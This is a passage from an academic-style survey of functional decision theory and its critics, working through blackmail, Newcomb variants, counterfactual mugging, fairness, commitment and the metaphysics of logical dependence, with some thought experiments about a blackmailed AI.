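FDT again recommends Left, this time to someone who can see the fine in the box. Her choice no longer looks insane, so some of the horror at FDT's verdict in Bomb probably did come from the burning. But she still knows that she will lose $1,000 if she takes Left and $100 if she takes Right, so the argument from Guaranteed Payoffs still applies. Schwarz admits that his own verdict on blackmail is "not much of an objection" to FDT, because neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

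## Good policies and rational acts

Most critics who say the blackmailed man should pay agree that he would be better off being the kind of man who refuses. The post *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* says nobody disputes that one-boxers do better on average, but that decision theory is about what is rational. So FDT needs an argument that the act the better policy prescribes is also the rational one.

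Heighn thinks there is no gap between good policies and rational acts. In a passage that omnizoid quotes in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn argues that the only way to do something is to have a decision procedure that does it, so asking what to do is the same as asking what kind of agent to be. This shows that a man cannot refuse blackmail without being someone who refuses, but not that whatever makes it good to be such a man also gives him a reason to refuse. His advantage came from the blackmailer's prediction, which she has already made. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn answers that the procedure also makes its decision in the predictor's head. The critics reject this claim about what depends on the choice.

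One commenter on omnizoid's post asked both sides to explain their dispute without the word "rational", since they agree about who gets blackmailed and who ends up with more money. Another replied that one side is asking which act is most useful in this situation, while the other is asking which decision algorithm is most useful in general and what it would recommend here. If that is right, FDT's defenders have to show why someone already holding the letter should ask the second question. Yudkowsky and Soares offer three arguments, which they present for the transparent boxes but mean to apply generally.

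### Precommitment

If they knew about the problem in advance, CDT and EDT agents would both commit themselves to taking only box B when they see that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had committed to it. The predictor responds to the behaviour, so an FDT agent gets the same result without an actual commitment, which would take foresight and sometimes money.

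Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, does not think that a rational commitment makes the later act rational, because a bound agent no longer decides anything. By contrast, Ferrero (2010) argues in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* that someone who acts on an earlier decision is still in rational control of what she does, because the decision has authority over her but does not physically force her. On this account, keeping to a plan could be a rational act. But the account starts from a decision that somebody actually made, and the blackmailed man may never have thought about blackmail before.

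A case in Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, shows that the principle cannot hold without restriction. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to an agent. Last year she could have filled in a form that would take $100 off the price. Filling in the form and then joining would gain her $50, so that was the rational plan, but she can't remember whether she sent the form. If *p* is the probability that she did, joining now is worth:

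*p* × $50 + (1 − *p*) × (−$50) = $100*p* − $50

She should join only if *p* is at least one half. If she probably forgot the form, behaving as though she had sent it will probably lose her $50.

FDT gives the same advice, because joining today does not make it more likely that she sent the form. The gym rewards sending the form, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards the predicted behaviour itself. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore limit their principle to cases where someone responds to the behaviour itself. A causal theorist will answer that the boxes are like the gym, because leaving $1,000 behind now will not fill box B, although committing before the prediction would have. So only someone who already thinks that the prediction depends on the choice will find the restricted principle persuasive.

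Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a correct theory should endorse its own use. CDT doesn't, since it recommends that an agent stop using it in future problems of this kind, though not in ones already under way. They report that the causal theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this and call the inconsistency over time rational.

### The value of information

Economists commonly hold that a rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. An EDT agent facing transparent boxes does expect this. Suppose she can wear a blindfold, and the predictor forecasts what she will do while wearing it. With the blindfold on, she faces Newcomb's original problem, where she takes one box and gets $990,000 on average. If she can see, she takes both and averages $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 not to look. An FDT agent takes only the full box with or without the blindfold,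 so she would pay nothing for it.

This argument does not work against CDT in the same case. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see, so the blindfold is worthless to her. An evidentialist can also reply that the economists' rule is about information that changes only what the agent knows. Here the predictor responds differently to an agent who will look than to one who won't, and that response costs her the money.

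Yudkowsky and Soares rely little on either argument. They write that they would probably endorse binding or blindfolding oneself if that were important for getting more utility, and that the other two arguments get their force from the argument from utility.

### Utility

FDT agents almost always find box B full, while CDT and EDT agents almost always find it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone, whatever theory they hold, should be glad to hear that a daughter they love follows FDT. It would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children for fear that the children would believe it and do worse.

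In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that which agents do better depends on how we measure success. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do far better, and among people looking at boxes with the same contents, two-boxers do better. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets into each situation. Schwarz agrees that this matters to an engineer who wants to build an agent with the best possible life. He thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it does across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them, but admits that he can't prove this.

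In the comments on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, one defender proposed an experiment whose result depends heavily on which players we count. A thousand people, half of them with termites, would play XOR blackmail. In this game, an honest predictor sends a letter only if the recipient either has no termites and will pay or has termites and won't. The defender expected the results to prove EDT wrong. Suppose that half of the players with termites and half of those without would pay, and that the predictor makes no mistakes.

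| Average loss | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 players | $500,500 | $500,000 |
| Only those who get the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Refusing does better by $500 in the top row, and paying does better by $999,000 in the bottom row. An evidentialist who has received the letter will say that the bottom row is the relevant one, so the experiment could not settle the argument. Another commenter quoted the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, who suspects that agreeing on a measure of success is as hard as agreeing on a decision theory.

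Sjölander proposes an explicit measure, which is the average utility people would get if a policy-maker made everybody follow a given theory. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on how much that change would affect the forecasts. Let Δ be the increase in the chance of a two-boxing forecast when people switch from a theory that takes one box to a theory that takes both. The two-boxing theory does better if

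Δ < small prize ÷ large prize

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.1%. A predictor who uses only age, sex and education might be very accurate about people as they are now, but she would not notice the switch. Δ would then be zero, so the policy-maker should promote two-boxing. If she can also read signs of how people reason, such as their eye movements or neural activity, Δ could easily be large enough to favor one-boxing.

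This makes the argument from utility precise, but its conclusion is about which theory to spread. Critics can accept it and still say that anyone who faces a full box should take both boxes.

Schwarz has another explanation for why refusing seems to pay. An engineer could build a CDT agent with a vengeful streak, who would rather ruin the blackmailer than submit. Refusing would then be rational by CDT's standards, and blackmailers would leave this agent alone too. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* objects that changing what the agent wants replaces the problem instead of solving it. The objection is fair if the question is what a selfish man should do. But Schwarz's suggestion does weaken the inference from the success of real-life refusers to the truth of FDT, because they are often proud or angry.

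### Fair problems

No decision theory does best in every problem, because a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in *fair* problems. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor does not care how or why someone takes one box.

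Bentham's Bulldog replies that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, since it also ties the money to something that follows from the agent's theory. But an agent can get Newcomb's million by being someone who takes one box, whatever theory she follows, whereas no choice will get her money from a mind reader who pays only followers of EDT. Mind-reader cases like this give no reason to reject FDT, because someone could invent one against any theory.

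Schwarz's "Newcomb's Revenge" is harder to dismiss. A demon works out what the agent would do in the *original* Newcomb problem. If she would take both boxes there, the demon puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box. Otherwise, the demon leaves it empty. The agent may take the opaque box alone or add a transparent one holding $1,000. Everyone should take both boxes in this new problem, so people who would two-box in the original leave with $1,001,000 and people who would one-box leave with $1,000. The definition of fairness excludes this demon because the reward depends on behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no reason to think this demon less fair than the original one, because both reward a disposition.

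FDT can do better here than Schwarz allows. If an agent knows that such demons exist, her output for the original problem affects what she gets from both. Suppose that both demons are perfect predictors, and that a fraction *r* of the problems she might face are the revenge version. Her average payouts are:

One-boxing in the original: (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 + *r* × $1,000

Two-boxing in the original: (1 − *r*) × $1,000 + *r* × $1,001,000

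One-boxing is better if *r* is below about 49.98%. Above that, an FDT agent who understood her situation would two-box in Newcomb's problem. She loses to the demon only when she has no reason to expect it or when demons of the other kind are more common. One commenter argued that they are more common, since people constantly trust others because of their character and hardly ever punish trustworthiness. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so such encounters may not resemble Newcomb's problem once we include everything they want.

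The definition has another weakness. If someone punishes anybody who acts as a copy of an FDT agent would, the outcome depends only on the act, so the problem looks fair, but an FDT agent always loses. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this case themselves. They would prefer to compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent punished for acting like a copy of a CDT agent, but they know of no general way to convert one problem into the other.

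Schwarz's other complaint is about the words "depends only on her behaviour". An evidentialist will take them to mean evidential dependence, and by that standard EDT often does better. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't affect. Only FDT's own idea of dependence makes the restriction cover the cases where FDT wins. So fairness is a good defence against predictors who reward agents just for following a particular theory, but it can't independently prove that FDT is best.

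### Procreation

Schwarz also describes a case in which the agent's own choice seems to count against FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommends not having children, the man might well not exist.

Schwarz gives no numbers, but suppose that never existing is worth 0 to the agent, a miserable life 1 and a happy one 10. Let *s* be the chance that he would exist if FDT recommended having no children. A recommendation to have children is then worth 1, and a recommendation against it is worth 10*s*. If *s* is below 10%, FDT recommends having children. A CDT agent with the same father reasons that he already exists, so he has no children and lives happily.

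*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* answers that the two men face different problems, since only the FDT agent's father follows the same theory as his son. The post first supposes that both fathers follow CDT, and concludes that the FDT agent lives happily while the CDT agent is never born. This is a mistake, because a father who follows CDT chooses to have no children whichever theory his son would have held, so neither son is likely to exist.

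The post's other version, Procreation\*, works better. Each father follows the same theory as his child, so FDT agents exist and are miserable, while CDT agents mostly don't exist. omnizoid isn't persuaded, because the man in the original problem doesn't choose his father's theory, and people in that problem who follow CDT's advice have better lives. Heighn replies that the man doesn't choose whether to follow CDT either, but only whether to have children.

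A commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out that the chain of fathers must begin somewhere. The first man to face the choice did not owe his existence to a father who had made the same choice, so he had no reason to accept misery. Schwarz answered that his cases are possible because none of them assumes perfect correlation.

Even in the repaired version, an engineer who designed only the son would give him CDT, because the father has already decided and the son's design can't change that. FDT's advice looks good only to someone choosing for father and son together. FDT's defenders can use the argument from utility here only if they measure success across everyone who shares the function, not just over one agent's life.

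### Earlier plans and earlier standpoints

Philosophers were tying acts to earlier plans long before FDT, and they disagreed about when the choice that matters takes place.

Derek Parfit judged acts and policies separately. In a case he took from the economist Thomas Schelling, which Barnett retells, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave. Parfit held that taking the drug is rational but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Barnett disagrees that those acts are irrational, because they belong to the best available course of action. Barnett also thinks the man should let the robber escape without noting his license plate number, even if the man somehow survives without taking the drug. The drug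 serves to convince a robber who cannot predict what the man will do.

David Gauthier linked good policies to rational acts by assessing dispositions first. On his view, an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to have. The agent must have the disposition, but she need not have planned for the particular situation. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares should have discussed Gauthier, as well as Justin Fisher's similar "disposition-based" theory, since both responded to much the same cases.

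Under Edward McClennen's *resolute choice*, an agent who has actually adopted a plan should follow it through even when the next step, considered on its own, looks worse than an alternative. Bermúdez (2010) objects that resolute choice looks compelling to someone assessing the whole plan, but has to guide the agent at a point where departing from the plan would be better for her.

Other theories do not require an actual plan. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejects a defence of standard decision theory by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who argued that it doesn't count against a rule that it brings disaster only to agents who can't bind themselves. His *cohesive* decision theory tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. The agent compares strategies that give an act for every decision problem, and rates them by the beliefs she should have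 had before she had any evidence. According to Barnett, Meacham says little about why those beliefs should guide a choice now.

Barnett proposes a policy-based version of CDT in which the agent intervenes on her policy and considers only its physical effects. Barnett locates the policy at the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, such as a program's original source code. Soares and Fallenstein argued that in retro blackmail, even a causal theorist who evaluates policies can't recommend the protective rewrite, because the researcher works from an old copy of the code. Barnett replies that the original code physically causes both the copy and the program's later choice, so a theorist who starts from the original code will recommend the rewrite.

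The same rule distinguishes between cases of twins that FDT treats alike. If a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent from it, what is on the whiteboard is the policy of both agents, and each should cooperate with the other. If the professor only tells the students to use their favorite decision theory, and they happen to choose the same one, each agent's policy begins with the student who designed it. Neither policy then affects the other, so Barnett's theory no longer gives the agents the same reason to cooperate. Under FDT, they should cooperate in both cases because they compute the same function.

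| View | Where the agent stands when she compares options | Does it bind someone who never made a plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit | At each act | No |
| Gauthier | At the choice of a disposition | Yes, if she has the disposition |
| McClennen | When she adopted her plan | No |
| Meacham | Before she had any evidence | Yes |
| Barnett | Where her decision procedure began | Yes |
| FDT | At her function's output, without conditioning on what she has seen | Yes |

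According to Parfit and McClennen, therefore, a blackmailed man who has never considered the matter should pay, while according to the last three he should refuse if the blackmailer predicts accurately enough.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* (2009) tests how far back these standpoints lie. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $100. On heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. He tells her all this after the coin has landed tails, and asks for the money. If his predictions are perfect, the policy of paying is worth:

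0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refusing is worth nothing. But there is now no chance of the $10,000, so CDT and EDT agents refuse.

In Vaniver's bet, where the loser could back out after the toss, the agent had called a side beforehand. Here she agreed to nothing, and under McClennen's theory she has no reason to pay. The case also differs from blackmail because her policy doesn't affect what she observes, since tails has a probability of one half whether or not she pays. But her output for "tails" does change what she would have received on heads. An FDT agent pays because she averages over what she might have seen, and so counts what she would have received on heads.

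Under Barnett's theory, whether the agent should pay depends on whether she keeps the result of the toss fixed. Barnett decides that the agent should set aside anything that happened between the origin of her policy and her act, and so should pay. Barnett admits having no compelling argument for this in the mugging itself, and relies on Parfit's hitchhiker, where setting aside the safe arrival saves the agent's life. That support is limited, because the hitchhiker has received something for his $1,000 and the mugging victim never will.

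Even if she pays in this case, she can still turn away a trickster who keeps tossing until he gets tails and only then tells his story. With him, heads never leads to a prize, so the policy of paying is worth −$100, and under all these theories she should refuse.

Suppose the coin landed the day before a programmer wrote the agent's code. The toss came before her policy, so Barnett's rule lets her treat it as settled, and she should refuse. Meacham's theory starts from a point before all evidence, so she should still pay. FDT's answer depends on where the result enters its formula. If she learned it by observation, however long ago, it is part of *x*, which she does not condition on, and she pays. If the programmer wrote it into her starting beliefs, it is part of *P*, and she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their equations do not specify how an agent should arrive at her starting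 beliefs. This gap matters little in the blackmail case, because the man has clearly observed the letter.

### A theory of commitment

The 2026 proposal that supplied Bomb\* would end the dispute by giving up the word "rational". On this proposal, FDT's defenders have been studying commitment and mistaking it for decision theory. Ordinary decision theory can keep its verdict that a threatened man would do better to pay. Commitment theory is about what he should have made himself do, and it first recommends committing now, in general, to whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Someone who does this will then act like an FDT agent. If a letter comes, he will refuse to pay out of something like loyalty to his past self, and he need not believe that refusing affects the past.

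This makes the advice easier to accept, and it fits Schwarz's view that a rational agent might end up taking one box without rationally deciding to. But it requires a defender of FDT to concede the critics' main claim, that refusing is not the rational act once the threat has arrived. The proposal also depends on people being able to commit themselves so firmly. Its author compares this to resolving at night to get up early, but leaves open whether anyone could keep such a commitment in front of a bomb. The author ultimately does not accept the framing, and thinks that the metaphysical questions it was meant to avoid will come back.

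FDT and commitment theory also differ over a man who first hears of commitment theory after the blackmailer's letter has arrived. He had made no commitment when the blackmailer studied him. Committing now may protect him from later blackmailers, but he can make an exception for this one, as a CDT agent would for any problem already under way. Under FDT, he should refuse this blackmailer too. According to commitment theory, such exceptions matter little in practice, because hardly anyone has been predicting people closely enough before they commit.

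The proposal calls the general commitment good by definition, but that holds for only some of the cases the commitment covers. It is good to commit now to whatever it is good *now* to have committed to. That includes paying on future coin tosses, and on past tosses whose results the agent doesn't know. It doesn't include paying on a toss that she has already seen land tails, because that commitment would only cost her $100. Committing to pay would have been good before the toss, but she needs a further reason to act on that now.

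## What refusing is supposed to change

That further reason would have to hold even for an agent that never had a chance to commit to anything. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), a post by the same author as the commitment proposal, gives the example of an AI that is blackmailed as soon as it is created, before it has ever thought about blackmail or had time to modify itself.

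Suppose an AI has received a letter from a blackmailer who threatens everybody who would pay and, by mistake, 0.09% of those who would refuse. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. Nobody else will ever learn how the AI responded, so refusing would not deter anyone, and it is hard to see what it could improve.

The post's author thinks FDT and an ordinary view of the world diverge only in cases like this, since almost everyone agrees that it is good beforehand to become someone who will refuse. The author finds three ways to make sense of refusing, and each is a claim about what exists. The author thinks something like these claims is true, but complains that FDT's defenders don't state them, even though most people would not readily accept them.

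### Other branches of reality

Refusing would have a point if reality had many branches, each with a copy of the AI that computes the same function. Imagine 10,000 equally real branches that differ only in whether the blackmailer makes a mistake. If the function outputs "pay", a letter arrives in every branch. If it outputs "refuse", letters arrive only in the nine branches where the blackmailer makes a mistake. By refusing, an AI that receives a letter loses $999,000 more than it would by paying, but the copies in the other 9,991 branches each save $1,000.

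Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), comes closest to this view. In a comment on the post, Dai points out that his first account of UDT, in 2009, made its metaphysics explicit by describing the agent as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures. Dai suggested that a general decision theory should assume by default that all mathematical structures exist physically, an idea called the Level 4 multiverse. The post also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who is unsure whether he is thinking about worlds that don't exist or whether "it's us who don't exist".

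Dai allowed for a weaker version, in which the agent cares about the other structures whether or not they physically exist. The post's author calls this a formal trick, arguing that people care only about things they believe, on a gut level, to be real. Even if people can care in this way, the weaker version gives a reason to refuse only to agents who do, which excludes an AI that cares only about what happens to itself.

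Selfishness is a problem even if the branches are real. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), published by MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, an unnamed correspondent argues to Soares that an agent who cares only about its own life from now on, and not about other instances of itself, should do whatever is best given what it knows. Soares concedes that no argument could make a true CDT agent abandon CDT in a problem that began in its past, and the new AI's problem began before the AI existed.

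The branches also leave part of the comparison unexplained. Either all 10,000 branches contain a letter or only nine do, depending on what the function outputs. But a function has only one output for a given input, so there are no other branches in which it outputs something else. Dai raises a related difficulty about logic. It makes sense to say that all possible worlds exist, but it seems to make no sense to say that impossible ones do. If a counterfactual mugger used a digit of pi instead of a coin, there would be no branch in which the digit was different.

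### A situation that refusing makes inconsistent

Soares's own explanation requires only one reality. In MIRI's exchange, he argues that an agent's power to decide is the power to make some descriptions of the world contradictory. If a program ranks its options and outputs the best one, any description in which it outputs a worse one is contradictory.

In his example, an agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Someone tells her that she will take the $100 only if a ray strikes her. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1, and the statement proves true. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100, and the statement proves false. Whether the story is consistent therefore depends on how the agent chooses.

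Soares applies the same idea to predictors. If the blackmailer never made mistakes, an AI that would refuse on receiving a letter could not receive one. Refusing would make its situation inconsistent, so the actual world would be the one without a letter. One objection is that the AI is already holding the letter. Soares replies that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient". He argues that a predictor has to imagine the agent in a situation before she knows whether that situation will arise, so the agent should choose as if it did not yet know whether its situation was consistent.

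In *Notes on Can you control the past*, a set of comments addressed to Joe Carlsmith, Soares imagines that someone offers you either a cookie or a bonk on the head, and adds that you are going to choose the bonk. Taking the cookie would contradict what they said, so you can't compare your options until you know what happens if you take it. Soares thinks that Parfit's hitchhiker is in the same position at the cash machine. If the driver is a perfect predictor, the hitchhiker's arrival in the city already implies that he will pay. The story also specifies that people who would not pay die in the desert, so he should imagine dying there when he considers keeping the money.

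This explanation fits less well when the predictor makes mistakes, because then an agent really can refuse with the letter in hand. Soares suggests splitting the problem into the case where the predictor is right and the case where she is wrong. For the new AI, the split looks like this:

| | Probability | Effect of refusing instead of paying | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| She judges refusers correctly | 0.9991 | Saves $1,000 | +$999.10 |
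| She mistakes refusers for payers | 0.0009 | Costs an extra $999,000 | −$899.10 |

Refusing is better by $100, as it was for the man facing the same blackmailer. Soares argues that all the main theories agree about what to do when the predictor is wrong and about how to combine the cases, so they must disagree about the case where she is right. He thinks the contradiction in that case makes FDT's answer look reasonable.

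But these are the probabilities before the letter arrived. An AI that has the letter and is going to refuse can be certain that it is in the bottom row. Carlsmith makes this point about the hitchhiker, who could reason that if he keeps the money, he must be in the case where keeping it is right. Soares replies that the hitchhiker would then be treating the driver's accuracy as something he controls. Soares is right that refusing doesn't cause the predictor to make a mistake. But the AI can still infer from the letter and its intention to refuse that the predictor has made one. The original dispute is about whether the AI should use that information, and splitting the problem into cases doesn't resolve it.

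Soares's position requires that the hitchhiker would be in the desert if he didn't pay. Carlsmith suggests that a critic might call this claim "flat out metaphysically wrong". Soares accepts this as a valid kind of objection, unlike the complaint that he turns down a guaranteed payoff. He then makes the same objection to CDT, because it treats contradictory situations as possible.

Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past* (2021) defends a milder claim, that nobody can change a past event but an agent's choice can settle what was true all along. This is easiest to accept for events that the agent hasn't observed, such as what an identical twin did in another room. Soares himself says that if two exact copies of him lived at different times, they could control only the parts of the later copy's past that it had not yet observed, because once the two had seen different things they would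 no longer be exact copies. The claim is harder to accept in the blackmail case, where the AI has already observed the letter.

### The agent as a computation

One can also explain refusal by treating the AI as the abstract function that both the machine and the blackmailer's model of it compute, rather than as the machine holding the letter. That function comes logically before both the forecast and the response. If its output is "refuse", the blackmailer will probably not send a letter for the machine to answer.

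The post's author considers this the most natural reading of the graphs in the FDT paper. In that paper, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who sees a full box and describes her current thoughts as a procedure that the predictor is predicting and that is "(maybe) implemented by my body". The "maybe" is important because if she might be a procedure that no body is carrying out, she can doubt that anyone is really looking at a full box.

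Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, supports this interpretation in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation that Rob Bensinger published. Garrabrant says LessWrong readers find it obvious that "I am an algorithm", but most decision theorists haven't really considered the idea. He sees the FDT paper mostly as an argument for identifying with one's algorithm, and Bensinger agrees that this was its main subject.

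In *Notes on Can you control the past*, Soares does not go quite so far. He denies that he, as a whole person, can control the past, but he thinks his decision procedure controls whatever comes after each place where something computes it. For example, a predictor might be able to tell that he would one-box but not what he would draw on a whiteboard. She has modelled only the small part of him that makes simple decisions, and her forecast depends on that part.

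This avoids saying that a whole person exists inside the predictor's head, but it separates the function from the agent who pays. The new AI could agree that its function does well by outputting "refuse" and still object that the machine with the letter will lose $1,000,000. Soares would answer that an agent can choose only what its decision algorithm selects. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the algorithm should count savings that the machine will never receive.

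It is also unclear which computation an agent is. A commenter on *Can you control the past* asks "which algorithm are you, and what instances are running you?" The same machine computes many functions. Some take every detail of the letter as input, and others take only the fact that it is a threat. A blackmailer may have modelled one of these functions and not another.

Identifying with a function is not enough to justify refusing, because FDT also has the agent set aside what it has seen, and Garrabrant treats whether to do that as a separate question. To refuse, the AI also has to doubt that any machine has received the letter, or have some other reason to disregard it.

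### The simulation inside the predictor

The AI can have one kind of doubt about the letter without assuming any unusual metaphysics. If the blackmailer predicts the AI's response by running an exact copy of it, the AI may be that copy, as some defenders said of the agent in Bomb. The copy's response physically causes her to send the threat or not, so even a CDT agent has a reason to refuse if the copy cares about what happens to the original.

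That reason is not always strong enough. Suppose the AI thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the original, and expects the other one to pay. If it is the copy and pays, the original will receive a threat and pay too. If it is the copy and refuses, there will be no threat. Its average losses according to CDT are:

Paying: 0.5 × demand + 0.5 × demand = demand

Refusing: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × damage = half the damage

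It therefore refuses only if the demand is more than half the damage.

| | Loss from paying | Loss from refusing | CDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-trading program (demand $100 million, damage $150 million) | $100 million | $75 million | Refuse |
| Mechanical blackmail (demand $1,000, damage $1,000,000) | $1,000 | $500,000 | Pay |

The result for mechanical blackmail changes if the AI expects both versions of itself to refuse. A perfect predictor would then never threaten the original, so the AI can conclude that it is the copy when it gets the letter. If it paid, the predictor would threaten the original, which would refuse and lose $1,000,000, so the AI refuses. CDT can lead the AI to pay or to refuse depending on what it expected, and either expectation proves correct. FDT recommends refusing regardless of what the AI expected.

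Many predictors don't run simulations. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* excludes them for this reason, and notes that FDT can change an agent's choice even when the predictor is right only 60% of the time. For example, suppose a blackmailer reads a short summary of the AI's code and correctly identifies 60% of the AIs that would pay and 60% of those that would refuse. She demands $100 to keep a secret whose release would be as bad as losing $140.

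Paying: 0.6 × $100 = $60

Refusing: 0.4 × $140 = $56

FDT recommends refusing as long as her judgment depends on the AI's function. A CDT agent with the letter compares $100 with $140 and pays, because it has no reason to wonder whether it is a summary of some code.

Some defenders reply that even a rough model contains the part of the agent that makes the decision, so that part can't tell whether it is in the model or the original. The post's author objects that the AI also has the evidence of its full experience of reading a letter. To get FDT's numbers from this kind of uncertainty, the AI would have to ignore all its evidence that the experience is happening, and not merely doubt that the letter is genuine. If it gave that evidence any weight, it would pay more often than FDT recommends. A commenter answers that the AI can be confident that it is having the experience, as long as its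 decision rule doesn't use that fact. This describes FDT fairly but no longer explains refusal by uncertainty, because an AI that is sure it is the original still needs a reason for its decision rule to ignore this.

### Whether FDT can do without metaphysics

Yudkowsky and Soares write that an agent can follow FDT's procedure without accepting any particular view of free will, possible worlds, or "what an agent 'really' can and cannot do".

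This seems right as a claim about following the procedure. An AI could apply the formula without believing in other branches, just as someone can use probabilities without believing in parallel universes. The post more or less grants this formally, but denies that it makes sense of refusing.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that FDT agents are deluded because they act as though they could control abstract functions and past events. They reply that in a deterministic world, a CDT agent can truly take only one act, yet she imagines several and takes the one with the best results. Likewise, an FDT agent imagines several outputs of her function, though only one is possible. They conclude that any principled objection to her "controlling" her function would apply equally to a deterministic CDT agent "controlling" her act.

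This works against anyone who rejects FDT only because it involves imagining something impossible. But the post's objection is narrower. When a CDT agent imagines paying or refusing, both possibilities fit everything it has observed, and whichever it chooses will turn out to be real. When an FDT agent imagines refusing, it mostly imagines a world in which it never received the letter it is reading, and that world can't turn out to be real. Only FDT has the agent imagine that its own situation never arose, and determinism doesn't make this less strange.

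A defender can reply that CDT sometimes requires an agent to imagine away other things it knows. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman in Damascus who learns that Death is coming for her the next day. Death predicts perfectly and will wait in whichever city she chooses. Fleeing to Aleppo would cost her $1,000, and surviving would be worth $1,000,000. If she follows CDT and expects to stay, she calculates that fleeing would save her life, even though she knows Death would then be in Aleppo. An FDT agent stays and saves the $1,000.

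So CDT disregards what the woman knows about the predictor, and FDT disregards what the AI has seen. The two are most alike when the predictor is perfect. If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, a CDT agent that imagines refusing the letter is imagining something that happens to 0.09% of refusers. It still ignores a strong correlation but imagines nothing impossible, whereas FDT still has the AI imagine that there is no letter.

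Several commenters on the post say that none of this requires metaphysics. One suggests that an agent could count an act as good if it belongs to the most successful strategy, while keeping ordinary beliefs about what is real and using them to predict what it will see. Another compares refusing to folding in poker because of a dice roll, a kind of strategy that game theorists recommend without talking about other realities. But the comparison is misleading. When a player's best strategy is to choose at random between folding and raising, both have the same expected value against her opponent's strategy. She therefore gives up nothing on average by folding, whereas the AI gives up $999,000 by refusing.

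The suggestion about successful strategies is more promising, because it shows that an FDT agent needn't have false beliefs. The post's author asks in what sense refusing is the most successful strategy for an AI that already has the letter. The commenter answers that refusing has the best results when the AI varies its strategy in its model. But those results occur in situations that the AI knows it is not in. A defender who rejects all three metaphysical explanations therefore has to assume, as a basic principle, that such results count, and a critic need not accept that principle. Dai, in another comment that the post quotes, suggests that MIRI might have interested more academic philosophers by presenting this work as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realized.

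## Defining logical dependence and its direction

Applying that principle requires knowing which results depend on the agent's choice. In FDT's formula, the graph *G* specifies these dependencies. If *G* has an arrow from a blackmail victim's output to the blackmailer's forecast, refusing can be the right choice under FDT. Without that arrow, the victim should pay, as under CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given. They point out that Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed causal graphs, explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for the arrows of logical dependence that FDT also needs, and Yudkowsky and Soares are not sure that Pearl's framework can accommodate them. Soares and Levinstein say the classic problems don't require such an account, but they think a full version of FDT will need theories of logical counterfactuals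 and of when two algorithms are similar.

### An "if" that contradicts arithmetic

Ordinary deduction is useless after a counterpossible supposition, such as that a decision function has a different output, because it can then prove anything. For example, if 6288 + 1048 = 3159, then 7336 = 3159, since the sum is also 7336. Subtracting 3159 from both sides gives 4177 = 0, and dividing by 4177 gives 1 = 0. Multiplying by a million gives 1,000,000 = 0, so a full box B, which holds $1,000,000, is worth the same as an empty one.

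The "if" of elementary logic does no better, because it makes a conditional true whenever the "if" clause is false. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and has become certain that she will take the $5. "If I take the $10, something terrible will happen" is then true because she won't take the $10. If she acts on this conditional, she takes the $5, as she was certain she would.

Philosophers usually evaluate a counterfactual by considering a possible world that differs as little as possible from ours. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* describes a version of CDT that works this way. The agent *images* her probabilities on an act, which on the best-known interpretation means moving each world's probability to the most similar world where she does the act. Her decision function has the same output in every possible world, so FDT would need the most similar *impossible*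 world where the output is different.

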